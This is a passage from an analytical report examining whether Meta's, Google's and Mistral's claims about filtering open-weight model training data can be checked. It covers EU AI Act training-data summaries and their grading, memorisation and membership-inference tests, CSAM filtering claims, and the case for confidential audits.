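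The 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model came out on 14 August 2025, after the duty began, but it is probably too small to count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of data. Even if the model had trained on 14 trillion tokens, as the largest Gemma 3 model did, the total would be 6 × 270 million × 14 trillion, or about 2 × 10²².

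The later deadline for older models also leaves a gap in the information about newer ones. Mistral lists Small 3.1 as a "model dependency" of Ministral 3, and the Commission reserves that field for models made by modifying an existing one. Mistral therefore probably built Ministral 3 from Small 3.1's parameters. In such cases, the Commission lets a provider limit the new summary to the data used for the modification and refer readers to the original model's summary for the rest. But Small 3.1 dates from March 2025, so Mistral doesn't have to publish that model's summary until August 2027. Until then, the public may have no account of how Mistral filtered much of the data that Ministral 3 learned from.

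A different rule applies to models trained by distillation, whose providers have to name the models that generated their synthetic data and link to those models' summaries if they exist. Meta's "N/A" under dependencies for Muse Spark therefore doesn't show whether it was trained by distillation.

Some summaries seem to have appeared late. A week after Mistral released Ministral 3 and Large 3, Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that Mistral's new models and Google's Gemini 3 still had no meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that they had found none from any leading developer.

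Mistral labels its summary for the smallest Ministral model "v.1", so if AIAL's date of 31 July 2026 is right, Mistral probably first published it about eight months after the law required. Google's summary for Gemma 4, a model from April 2026, is also dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began. That is the date of the last update, so Google may have published an earlier version.

### Documentation for regulators

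The public summary is separate from the technical documentation that Article 53(1)(a) requires. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the origin of the training data and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". This covers filtering for any purpose, so a developer that had removed virology papers would have to describe that filtering. But the documentation isn't public. According to *obligations on gpai providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, providers give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or national authorities on request.

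Open-source models can be exempt from this documentation under certain conditions, unless they pose "systemic risk", according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the start of enforcement. Muse Glimmer has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so Meta may not have to describe the model's filtering even to a regulator.

Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. By the same estimate as before, the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, took about 2.3 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold if Meta trained it on more than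 about 40 trillion tokens.

### The Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks. To comply with the Act, they can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

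The safety chapter is the part of the EU rules closest to weapons-specific filtering, because it requires signatories to consider risks that include chemical and biological weapons. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as examples of possible mitigations, along with measures such as training a model to refuse requests. Signatories can choose other mitigations, so signing isn't evidence that a company filters out weapons knowledge.

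Google and Mistral both signed the Code, according to Arab 48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't. It must still meet the Act's requirements but can choose another way to do so. Although it didn't sign, Meta is the only one of the three to have publicly credited pretraining data filtering with helping a model refuse requests about weapons.

### The child-safety pledge

All three companies joined the 2024 pledge organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, which is more specific about training data than section 3.2 of the EU form. The signatories promised to detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material, as in Mistral's version, and to avoid data sources with a known risk of containing it. They also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, because a model can combine the two even if its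 training data contains no images of abuse.

The pledge is voluntary and doesn't set a standard for how much material the filters must catch. The best evidence that signatories have acted on it is Google's statement about CSAM filtering in the Gemma 4 card and Meta's account of scanning images for Llama 3, though Meta may have started that work before the pledge.

### How AIAL graded the summaries

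AIAL searched for public summaries and assessed how well each one meets the aims of the law. On 2 December 2026, its overview listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which AIAL had found none. The list of models without summaries, which AIAL calls preliminary, includes DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google, and two of Mistral's coding models.

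The grading method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Methodology*). Reviewers ask up to 242 questions about each summary and score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply each score by a weight between 1 and 25 that reflects the question's importance, which is a matter of judgement. Each summary receives one percentage for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

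| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Ministral 3, all three sizes | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Mistral Small 4 | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |

A C+ requires at least 60%, a C at least 50% and a D+ at least 40%. The differences between the three companies are small. The AI Accountability Lab's detailed August review, *Gemma 4* (2026), gave the Gemma 4 summary 59.54% for transparency, which was a C. The later C+ may therefore reflect a change of less than half a percentage point. The summary for Ministral 3 3B scored 57.93%. Smaller developers have done much better. The Swiss AI Initiative received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness for its Apertus model, which suggests that the form isn't too difficult to complete well.

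Most of these marks are unrelated to filtering. Google lost many because it described its public datasets only in general terms, whereas the Commission asks for a list. The public-datasets part of the Gemma 4 summary scored 6.92% for transparency, while the data-processing part scored 90%. For Ministral 3 3B, AIAL gave the data-processing part 100% for transparency and 78.57% for usefulness.

The data-processing scores are less impressive than they look. The reviewers ask four questions about the removal of illegal content, worth 15 points each:

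- Did the provider describe any measures?
- Is the description easy to understand?
- Is it accurate?
- Did the provider leave out irrelevant information, such as how it selected data to make the model more capable?

The questions don't cover which types of content the provider removed, how much it removed or how much the filters missed. When grading accuracy, Blankvoort and colleagues assume that the information is correct unless the summary contradicts itself or contrary evidence emerges later, so a provider could receive full marks for describing a filter it never used.

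AIAL doesn't publish the marks for each question, but they can be calculated from its weights and percentages. Mistral must have received all 60 points for its answer on illegal content, even though the only types of content it named were "illegal" and "harmful". In that part of the form, it lost usefulness marks only on questions about copyright.

Google must have received 52.5. It scored 58.33% for completeness in that part, or 10.5 points out of 18. It got 3 points for stating whether it had signed the Code and 7.5 out of 15 for describing its measures against illegal content. The reviewers probably deducted the other 7.5 because Google wrote that its processing "may involve" filtering such content, though they don't explain the deduction in their notes.

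The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the company used the measure for a particular model. AIAL calls the wording "dangerously incomplete and misleading" from a legal standpoint. The same criticism applies to Google's "may involve".

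AIAL also complains that the summaries are very hard to find, and that Google covers a whole family of models in one document even when it trained them differently. When AIAL wrote this in August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the Commission asks for the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected (less for small companies). If a company says it blocks harmful domains, as Meta did for Llama 3, readers could use such a list to check whether any large site they consider harmful was still in the data. The list would reveal little about small sites, where much of the most hazardous text could be.

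More detail about sources might not be enough. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that companies' disclosures describe the data vaguely and barely explain how or why they processed it. His criticism includes disclosures made under a California law, in force since January 2026, that covers the cleaning and filtering of data as well as its sources. It also fits Meta's, Google's and Mistral's statements well. If a company explained why it defined "harmful" content as it did, outsiders could dispute its reasoning, which a bare list of methods doesn't let them do.

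### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than training data, including computing power and models' effects on society. The average company scored 40.69 out of 100. Meta and Google were in the middle group and Mistral in the bottom one. Orr notes that the index identified training data as one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Stanford CRFM gave Mistral zero for its disclosure of how it acquires data, citing the company's policy of not communicating about its datasets.

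The index is only indirect evidence about open-weight models. Meta's entry covers Llama 4, but Google's covers Gemini 2.5 and Mistral's covers Mistral Medium 3, which are both closed models. Google might well have scored differently for Gemma, whose technical reports and model cards include the statements on filtering described earlier. The index also appeared in December 2025, before AIAL had found any public summaries from Google or Mistral, so it can't reflect what those summaries disclose.

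### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name them. Meta, Google and Mistral had each published at least one summary by then, so they probably weren't in this group.

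In October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab 48 reported. The Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Hardwareluxx article about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over security incidents.

The maximum fine for failing to comply is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission expects providers to complete the form accurately and in good faith. The AI Office may check whether they have filled it in correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. It could still investigate a doubtful claim about filtering. According to Mondaq, it can demand further documents and, if those are insufficient, run its own evaluation of a model.

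The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. An employee could use them to report that a company had never used a filter described in its summary.

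## Could an outsider test the claims?

Outsiders can learn a lot about what Llama, Gemma and Mistral models know and will write, but very little of it shows whether a filter worked. Meta, Google and Mistral don't release their training data, and their statements omit the figures that a test would check. The nearest thing to published evidence is the memorisation tests that Meta and Google ran on their own models.

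### Five questions about three sentences

A filtering claim is easiest to test if the developer states five things: what category of content it removed, by what method, at what stage of training, how much it removed or how often the filter erred, and what measured effect this had on the model. The table applies these questions to the sentence about website and domain filters in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the CSAM item in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, and the sentence about safety classifiers in Mistral's public summary for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3.

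| Question | Llama 3 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Partly: personal data and adult content, plus undefined "unsafe" and "harmful" material | Yes: CSAM | Partly: "illegal content" |
| Method | Partly: removal by website or domain | No | Partly: filters, deduplication and classifiers, without details |
| Stage | Yes: pretraining | Partly: "data preparation", in a passage about the pretraining data | Partly: "data processing", which must include pretraining data |
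| Amount removed or error rate | No | No | No |
| Measured effect | No | No | No |

The last two rows matter most, because a number is something that a second person can measure again.

Google repeats its claim in a policy document on child safety, where it says it filters at several stages to exclude content "that violates our policies for child safety" and gives Gemma as an example. This suggests that the filter follows company policy as well as the law. The document doesn't explain how Google filters or how much it removes, and a second statement from the same company isn't independent confirmation of the first.

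### What would show a sentence to be false

Suppose a researcher found that Llama 3 could recite dozens of pages that exist only on one well-known pornographic website. This would not refute Meta's statement that its filters were "designed to remove" data from such sites, because a filter can fail to do what it was designed to do. Refuting that statement would take evidence from inside the company, such as records showing that Meta never built the filter. If Meta knew about the site, the recited pages would count against a firmer claim slightly earlier in the same paper, that Meta removes "domains with known adult content".

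Google's claim would be false if the company had filtered for CSAM only once, or not at all. Only internal records could show this. An abuse image in the training data would prove that the filters had missed something, but it wouldn't disprove the claim, because Google gives the exclusion of such content only as the aim of its filtering ("to ensure").

Mistral's claim is the strongest of the three if taken literally. It says its measures remove "any residual illegal content", so a single illegal document in the data would refute it. Mistral also reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and no known filter is perfect at that scale, so the literal claim is almost certainly false. A fairer reading is that Mistral was describing the measures' purpose, in which case an outsider could find any number of illegal documents without contradicting the company.

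Two of Google's phrases leave even less to test. Google's EU summary for Gemma 4 says that its processing "may involve" filtering harmful content, so no observation could contradict it. The model card says that Google removed "certain personal information". If Gemma 4 recited a private person's home address, Google could reply that home addresses weren't among the information it removed. The claim would be false only if Google had removed no personal information at all.

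An outsider could test a hypothetical claim such as "Before pretraining, we removed every email address from English web pages" because it specifies a data format, a source and a stage, and allows no exceptions. If the base model could complete many rare, genuine addresses that appear only on such pages, that would be evidence against the claim.

### What open weights let outsiders do

Anyone who downloads a model can send it as many prompts as they like, without a company's screening tools blocking the answers. They can also read the probability the model gives each possible next word, which companies often hide for closed models. Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 all come in base versions, so a tester can examine what the model learned in pretraining, before refusal training changed its answers.

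Four kinds of test bear on the filtering claims:

- **Memorised passages.** The tester gives the model the opening of a web page and checks whether it continues word for word.
- **Personal data.** The tester gives a name and a phrase such as "can be reached at", then compares the output with the person's real details.
- **Toxic text.** The tester gives the model the beginnings of many sentences and uses a classifier to score the endings.
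- **Specialist knowledge.** The tester asks technical questions, or compares the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers.

For the first two, the tester has to guess which pages the developer used. Mistral names Common Crawl as a source, so a tester could take pages from that archive, but Mistral doesn't say which ones it kept. If Ministral 3 can't continue a page, it may not have trained on that page, or it may not have memorised it. Meta and Google can test their own models without having to guess, because they can take the prompts straight from the training data.

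### The developers' memorisation tests

To test Llama 3, Meta's team built an index of the word sequences in its training data and picked passages that occur there at different frequencies. The team gave the base model the beginning of each passage and counted how often the output contained the true continuation word for word. It then weighted the results to reflect the make-up of the data.

The largest model exactly reproduced 50-token passages in English 1.13% of the time and 1,000-token passages across all languages 3.91% of the time. The team calls these rates low, but acknowledges that its test ignores near-copies and that other ways of choosing prompts might extract more.

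Google has used a similar test since the first Gemma. It gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and compares the next 50 it produces with the original. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* counts a passage as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens match, and as approximately memorised if changing up to a tenth of the output would make it match (an edit distance of 10%). Google then ran the memorised passages through its Cloud tool for detecting sensitive data. Meta reports no such check for personal data.

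| Model | Passages reproduced word for word | Personal data in the memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.47% | Not reported |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.26% | Not reported |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.60% | Not reported |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 1.13% | Not reported |
| Gemma 1 | Shown only in a chart | None of the most serious kind; some of less serious kinds |
| Gemma 2 | Below 0.1% | None of the most serious kind; 0.00026% of less serious kinds |
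| Gemma 3 | Shown only in a chart; lower than for earlier models | None detected |
| Gemma 4 | Not reported | Not reported |

The Llama figures are for 50-token English passages. They aren't directly comparable with Google's, because the two companies chose and weighted their passages differently.

Exact matches can also be a small part of what a model has memorised. For Gemma 3, Google found that approximate memorisation was on average roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation. If Llama 3 behaves similarly, Meta's figures leave out most of the text the model can reproduce exactly or nearly exactly. Near-copies matter for privacy because a letter with two words changed can still reveal someone's name and diagnosis.

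Google's figure for Gemma 2 is hard to interpret. Google describes 0.00026% as a share of the memorised data, or about one passage in 385,000. Fewer than one passage in 1,000 was memorised, so Google would have had to test about 385 million passages to find even one case. It may have done so, but for the first Gemma it sampled 10,000 documents from each part of the data. The percentage may instead be a share of all the passages tested, in which case the rate among memorised passages would be at least a thousand times higher.

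Google says in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that it filtered the data to reduce the risk of recitation. It used to publish a measurement for this claim, but the report includes no memorisation test.

### Do these results show that personal-data filtering worked?

Google's results for Gemma 3 are what one would expect if its filters had removed most personal data, but they might be roughly the same without a filter, because a model that memorises very little of its training data will reproduce very little personal data.

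Finding no personal data in the passages a model has memorised can be weak evidence that its training data was filtered. Suppose Google filtered out no personal data, 0.2% of passages contained some, and Gemma 3 had memorised 500 of the 1 million passages Google tested. If the model memorised passages with personal data as often as others, about one of the 500 would be expected to contain some, and the chance that none did would be 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it had memorised 50,000 passages, finding none with personal data would be strong evidence that such passages made up much less than 0.2% of the training data. Google doesn't publish the number of passages tested or the number memorised.

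The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that the detection tool uses broad rules and ignores context, so it produces many false alarms. This makes a result of zero more convincing, at least for information with a recognisable format. But if Google used the same tool to filter the training data, anything the tool can't recognise would have passed both the filter and the test. The test also checks only whether the model recites long passages. A model that can't recite any web page about a person might still correctly answer where she works.

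In Meta's results, memorisation rates don't track safety filtering in any simple way. Meta filtered Llama 2's data only lightly and blocked many more kinds of website for Llama 3, yet the memorisation rate for the 70-billion-parameter models rose from 0.47% to 0.60%. Meta also trained Llama 3 on far more text from a different mix of sources, so the rise doesn't show that the filters failed. Too many other things affect the rate; removing duplicates, for instance, lowers it even if the developer leaves every home address in the data.

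### Why behaviour says little about filtering

Tests of toxic text and specialist knowledge have the same problem as the weapons tests. If a model seems to lack knowledge, the cause may be its small size, a lack of relevant data or the tester's poor questions rather than a filter.

The Llama 3 results show that a model's size alone can strongly affect how many passages it recites. Meta prepared the training data for the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models in the same way, but the larger model recited more than four times as many passages. Someone who didn't know that the data was prepared in the same way might think Meta had cleaned the smaller model's data more thoroughly.

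A correct answer from a model doesn't prove that the developer left the subject unfiltered. A filter that catches 95% of the documents on a subject still leaves some in the training data. The model may also have inferred the answer from related facts, or learned it from a teacher model or synthetic data. For example, Google used Gemini 3 models to generate training data for Gemma 4, which could have reintroduced any facts Google had removed from the web pages.

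If a tester finds that Gemma 4 can explain how a toxin damages nerve cells, the explanation might come from a medical textbook that Google deliberately kept, a hazardous page that its filter missed, or text that Gemini wrote. All three would produce the same answer, but each has a different implication for Google's filtering.

### Membership inference

Membership inference methods might avoid this problem because they estimate whether a particular document was in a model's training data, instead of testing what the model knows.

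The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document. For a document with *n* tokens, the tester calculates the loss:

L = −(1/*n*) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

An outsider can look for evidence that a model trained on a document by measuring the model's loss on it. A lower loss means better predictions, and models tend to predict their training documents slightly better than similar documents they haven't seen. But any model will predict a standard legal disclaimer well, whether or not it trained on that copy. More careful tests therefore subtract the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the document. If the tested model does much better than the reference model, the document is more likely to have been in its training data. These tests need the model's probabilities, which outsiders can compute from open weights.

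A single document usually leaves only a faint signal in a large model. A web page of 1,000 tokens is about one part in 15.6 billion of Llama 3's training data, and because Meta removed duplicates, the model may have trained on the page only once. When Meta tested passages it knew were in the training data, its largest model failed to reproduce almost 99% of the 50-token ones. Comparing losses can detect traces too weak for the model to reproduce the text, but these are harder to distinguish from chance.

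If few of the tested pages were in the training data, even a modest error rate can make most of a test's positive results wrong. For example, a tester might have 10,000 hazardous pages, of which 100 were in the training data. A test that detects 20% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 20 pages correctly and 198 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of the flagged pages would be false positives.

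A tester can pool thousands of pages from one website, so that small differences in loss add up to a clear result for the whole site. This would suit Meta's claim about Llama 3, since Meta says it removed whole domains. But the tester would also need comparable pages that Meta certainly didn't use, and the obvious candidates are pages the site published after Meta stopped collecting data at the end of 2023. Those pages mention newer events and products, so Llama 3 might predict them less well for that reason alone. Other websites may also have copied the older pages, so the model could have learned their text even if Meta removed the original site.

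A reliable negative result would show that the pages weren't in the training data, but not whether Meta filtered them out or never collected them.

### The missing comparison

A fair test of a filter needs a second model that differs only in being trained on the unfiltered data, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, model size or something else could explain any difference between the models. The published accounts of filtering for Llama, Gemma and Mistral models don't mention such a comparison model, and outsiders can't train one without the original data.

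Training a second full-sized model without the safety filter would double the cost of pretraining, and releasing it would make a less protected model available to anyone. But a developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and publish only their scores.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a suitable method. To judge whether a small dataset was worth adding, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through training and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, with the new dataset weighted at 30% and the usual data at 70%. Meta could do the same with a sample of the documents its safety filters removed, and compare the result with a copy that continued training on the usual data alone.

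Each run would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or about 1/20,000 of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Concentrating the documents late in training would probably exaggerate their effect, since they are normally scattered through trillions of tokens, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to an exact measurement. It would still be more than any of the three developers has published about a safety filter, although the Llama 3 team says it ran experiments to compare settings for its quality filters.

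### Claims about child sexual abuse material

Outsiders can't test claims about CSAM filtering by looking for the material. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, and a researcher's good intentions are often no defence. Prompting a model to produce it can also be illegal.

Prompting would reveal little about the training images. Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and the experimental Llama 3 vision models accept images but produce only text, so they can't reproduce a training image. A tester would have to show the model abuse images and see how well it described them, which would be illegal and harmful.

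An organisation with legal authority to handle abuse images, such as a child-protection hotline, could check the training images, though the public can't. If the developer gave it hashes of those images, it could compare them with its list of hashes for known abuse images without anyone looking at a picture. This would detect only known images. Developers could also publish how many images they scanned, how many matched and how many they reported to the authorities. Meta says it scanned all the training images for its Llama 3 experiments, so it presumably knew the first two numbers.

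### Models with inspectable data

Some developers publish enough for outsiders to examine the training data directly. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases the training data for its OLMo models and the code that prepared it. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes code for reconstructing the data behind Apertus, which comes from public sources. A good grade for an EU summary reflects a different kind of openness. AIAL has graded summaries for two versions of Apertus but has no entry for OLMo.

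With the data and the filter code, a reader can replace many of the inferences above with direct checks:

- search the final data for a nerve agent, a home address or a blocked website;
- read the filter's rules and thresholds, and see which languages and kinds of document it covers;
- run the filter on a labelled sample and count what it misses and what it wrongly removes;
- compare the raw pages with the filtered ones, if the raw source is still available;
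- train a small pair of models with and without the filter.

If the developer of such a model claimed to have removed every page from a certain domain, a single search could refute it.

A search of published training text finds only what the reader thinks to look for, and a hazardous passage in unfamiliar vocabulary or another language can escape both the filter and the search. Readers can run published filter code to see what it does, but they have to trust that the developer ran the same version on the same data before training. Checking that would mean repeating at least part of the training. When a developer publishes instructions for rebuilding the dataset instead of the text itself, some of the original pages may have disappeared by the time anyone follows the instructions.

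Open data also does not make a model safe. A developer could publish a completely unfiltered dataset, and readers could confirm that it contained dangerous material.

### The case for keeping filters private

Publishing every detail of a filter makes it easier to evade. If a developer reveals that it drops pages with more than five words from a certain list, someone who wants a page in the training data can use five or fewer. This is most useful to people who plant text, such as spammers or attackers trying to make a model misbehave.

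A published filter can also lead readers to the material it removes. If the raw pages are public and the developer releases the filtered version, anyone can compare the two and collect the documents the filter rated most hazardous. A list of websites blocked for containing large amounts of personal data likewise shows readers where to find that data. For the most dangerous subjects, this is a strong argument against being as open as OLMo.

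Developers also compete on data. Building a good filter takes skilled work and many experiments, but a rival could quickly copy a published one.

These arguments against publishing word lists, thresholds, classifiers and documents are much weaker against describing the results. A hypothetical disclosure might read: "We filtered the pretraining data for instructions for making chemical weapons. The filter removed 0.6% of documents. In a labelled test set, it caught 91% of the target documents and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others." A rival couldn't rebuild the filter from this, and an attacker wouldn't learn where the documents came from or how to write one that would pass. The attacker would learn that some hazardous text probably remains, but that is true of any filter.

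Meta has published error rates for another safety tool, Llama Guard 3, which screens conversations with a model rather than training documents. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it caught 93.1% of unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones. Across other languages, it caught only 80.5%. Meta also released the classifier, so anyone can practise evading it. Meta evidently didn't think publishing a safety classifier's error rates was too risky in general, though a developer might reasonably be more secretive about a weapons filter. The gap between languages also shows why such figures are useful, because Meta describes its pretraining filters for other languages only as "similar" to the English ones.

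Outsiders would still have to take published error rates on trust. A developer could choose an easy test set, or define the filter's target so narrowly that it could hardly fail. Meta acknowledges a similar problem in the same paper, saying that outsiders can't reproduce its safety results because the tests are internal.

A confidential audit could deal with part of this. The developer would give an independent auditor access to the filter, the removed documents and the final data under a nondisclosure agreement. The auditor would check the filter's error rates, confirm from the training records that the model was trained on the filtered data, and publish only the conclusions.

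In the hypothetical example of a billion documents, the filter left 5,000 hazardous ones among about 990 million, or one in 198,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. The auditor would instead need experts to search the remaining data for likely cases, using different methods from the developer's, and then estimate how many they had missed. This would be expensive, and for some subjects the experts would need security clearance. For CSAM, the auditor would need legal authority to handle the material.
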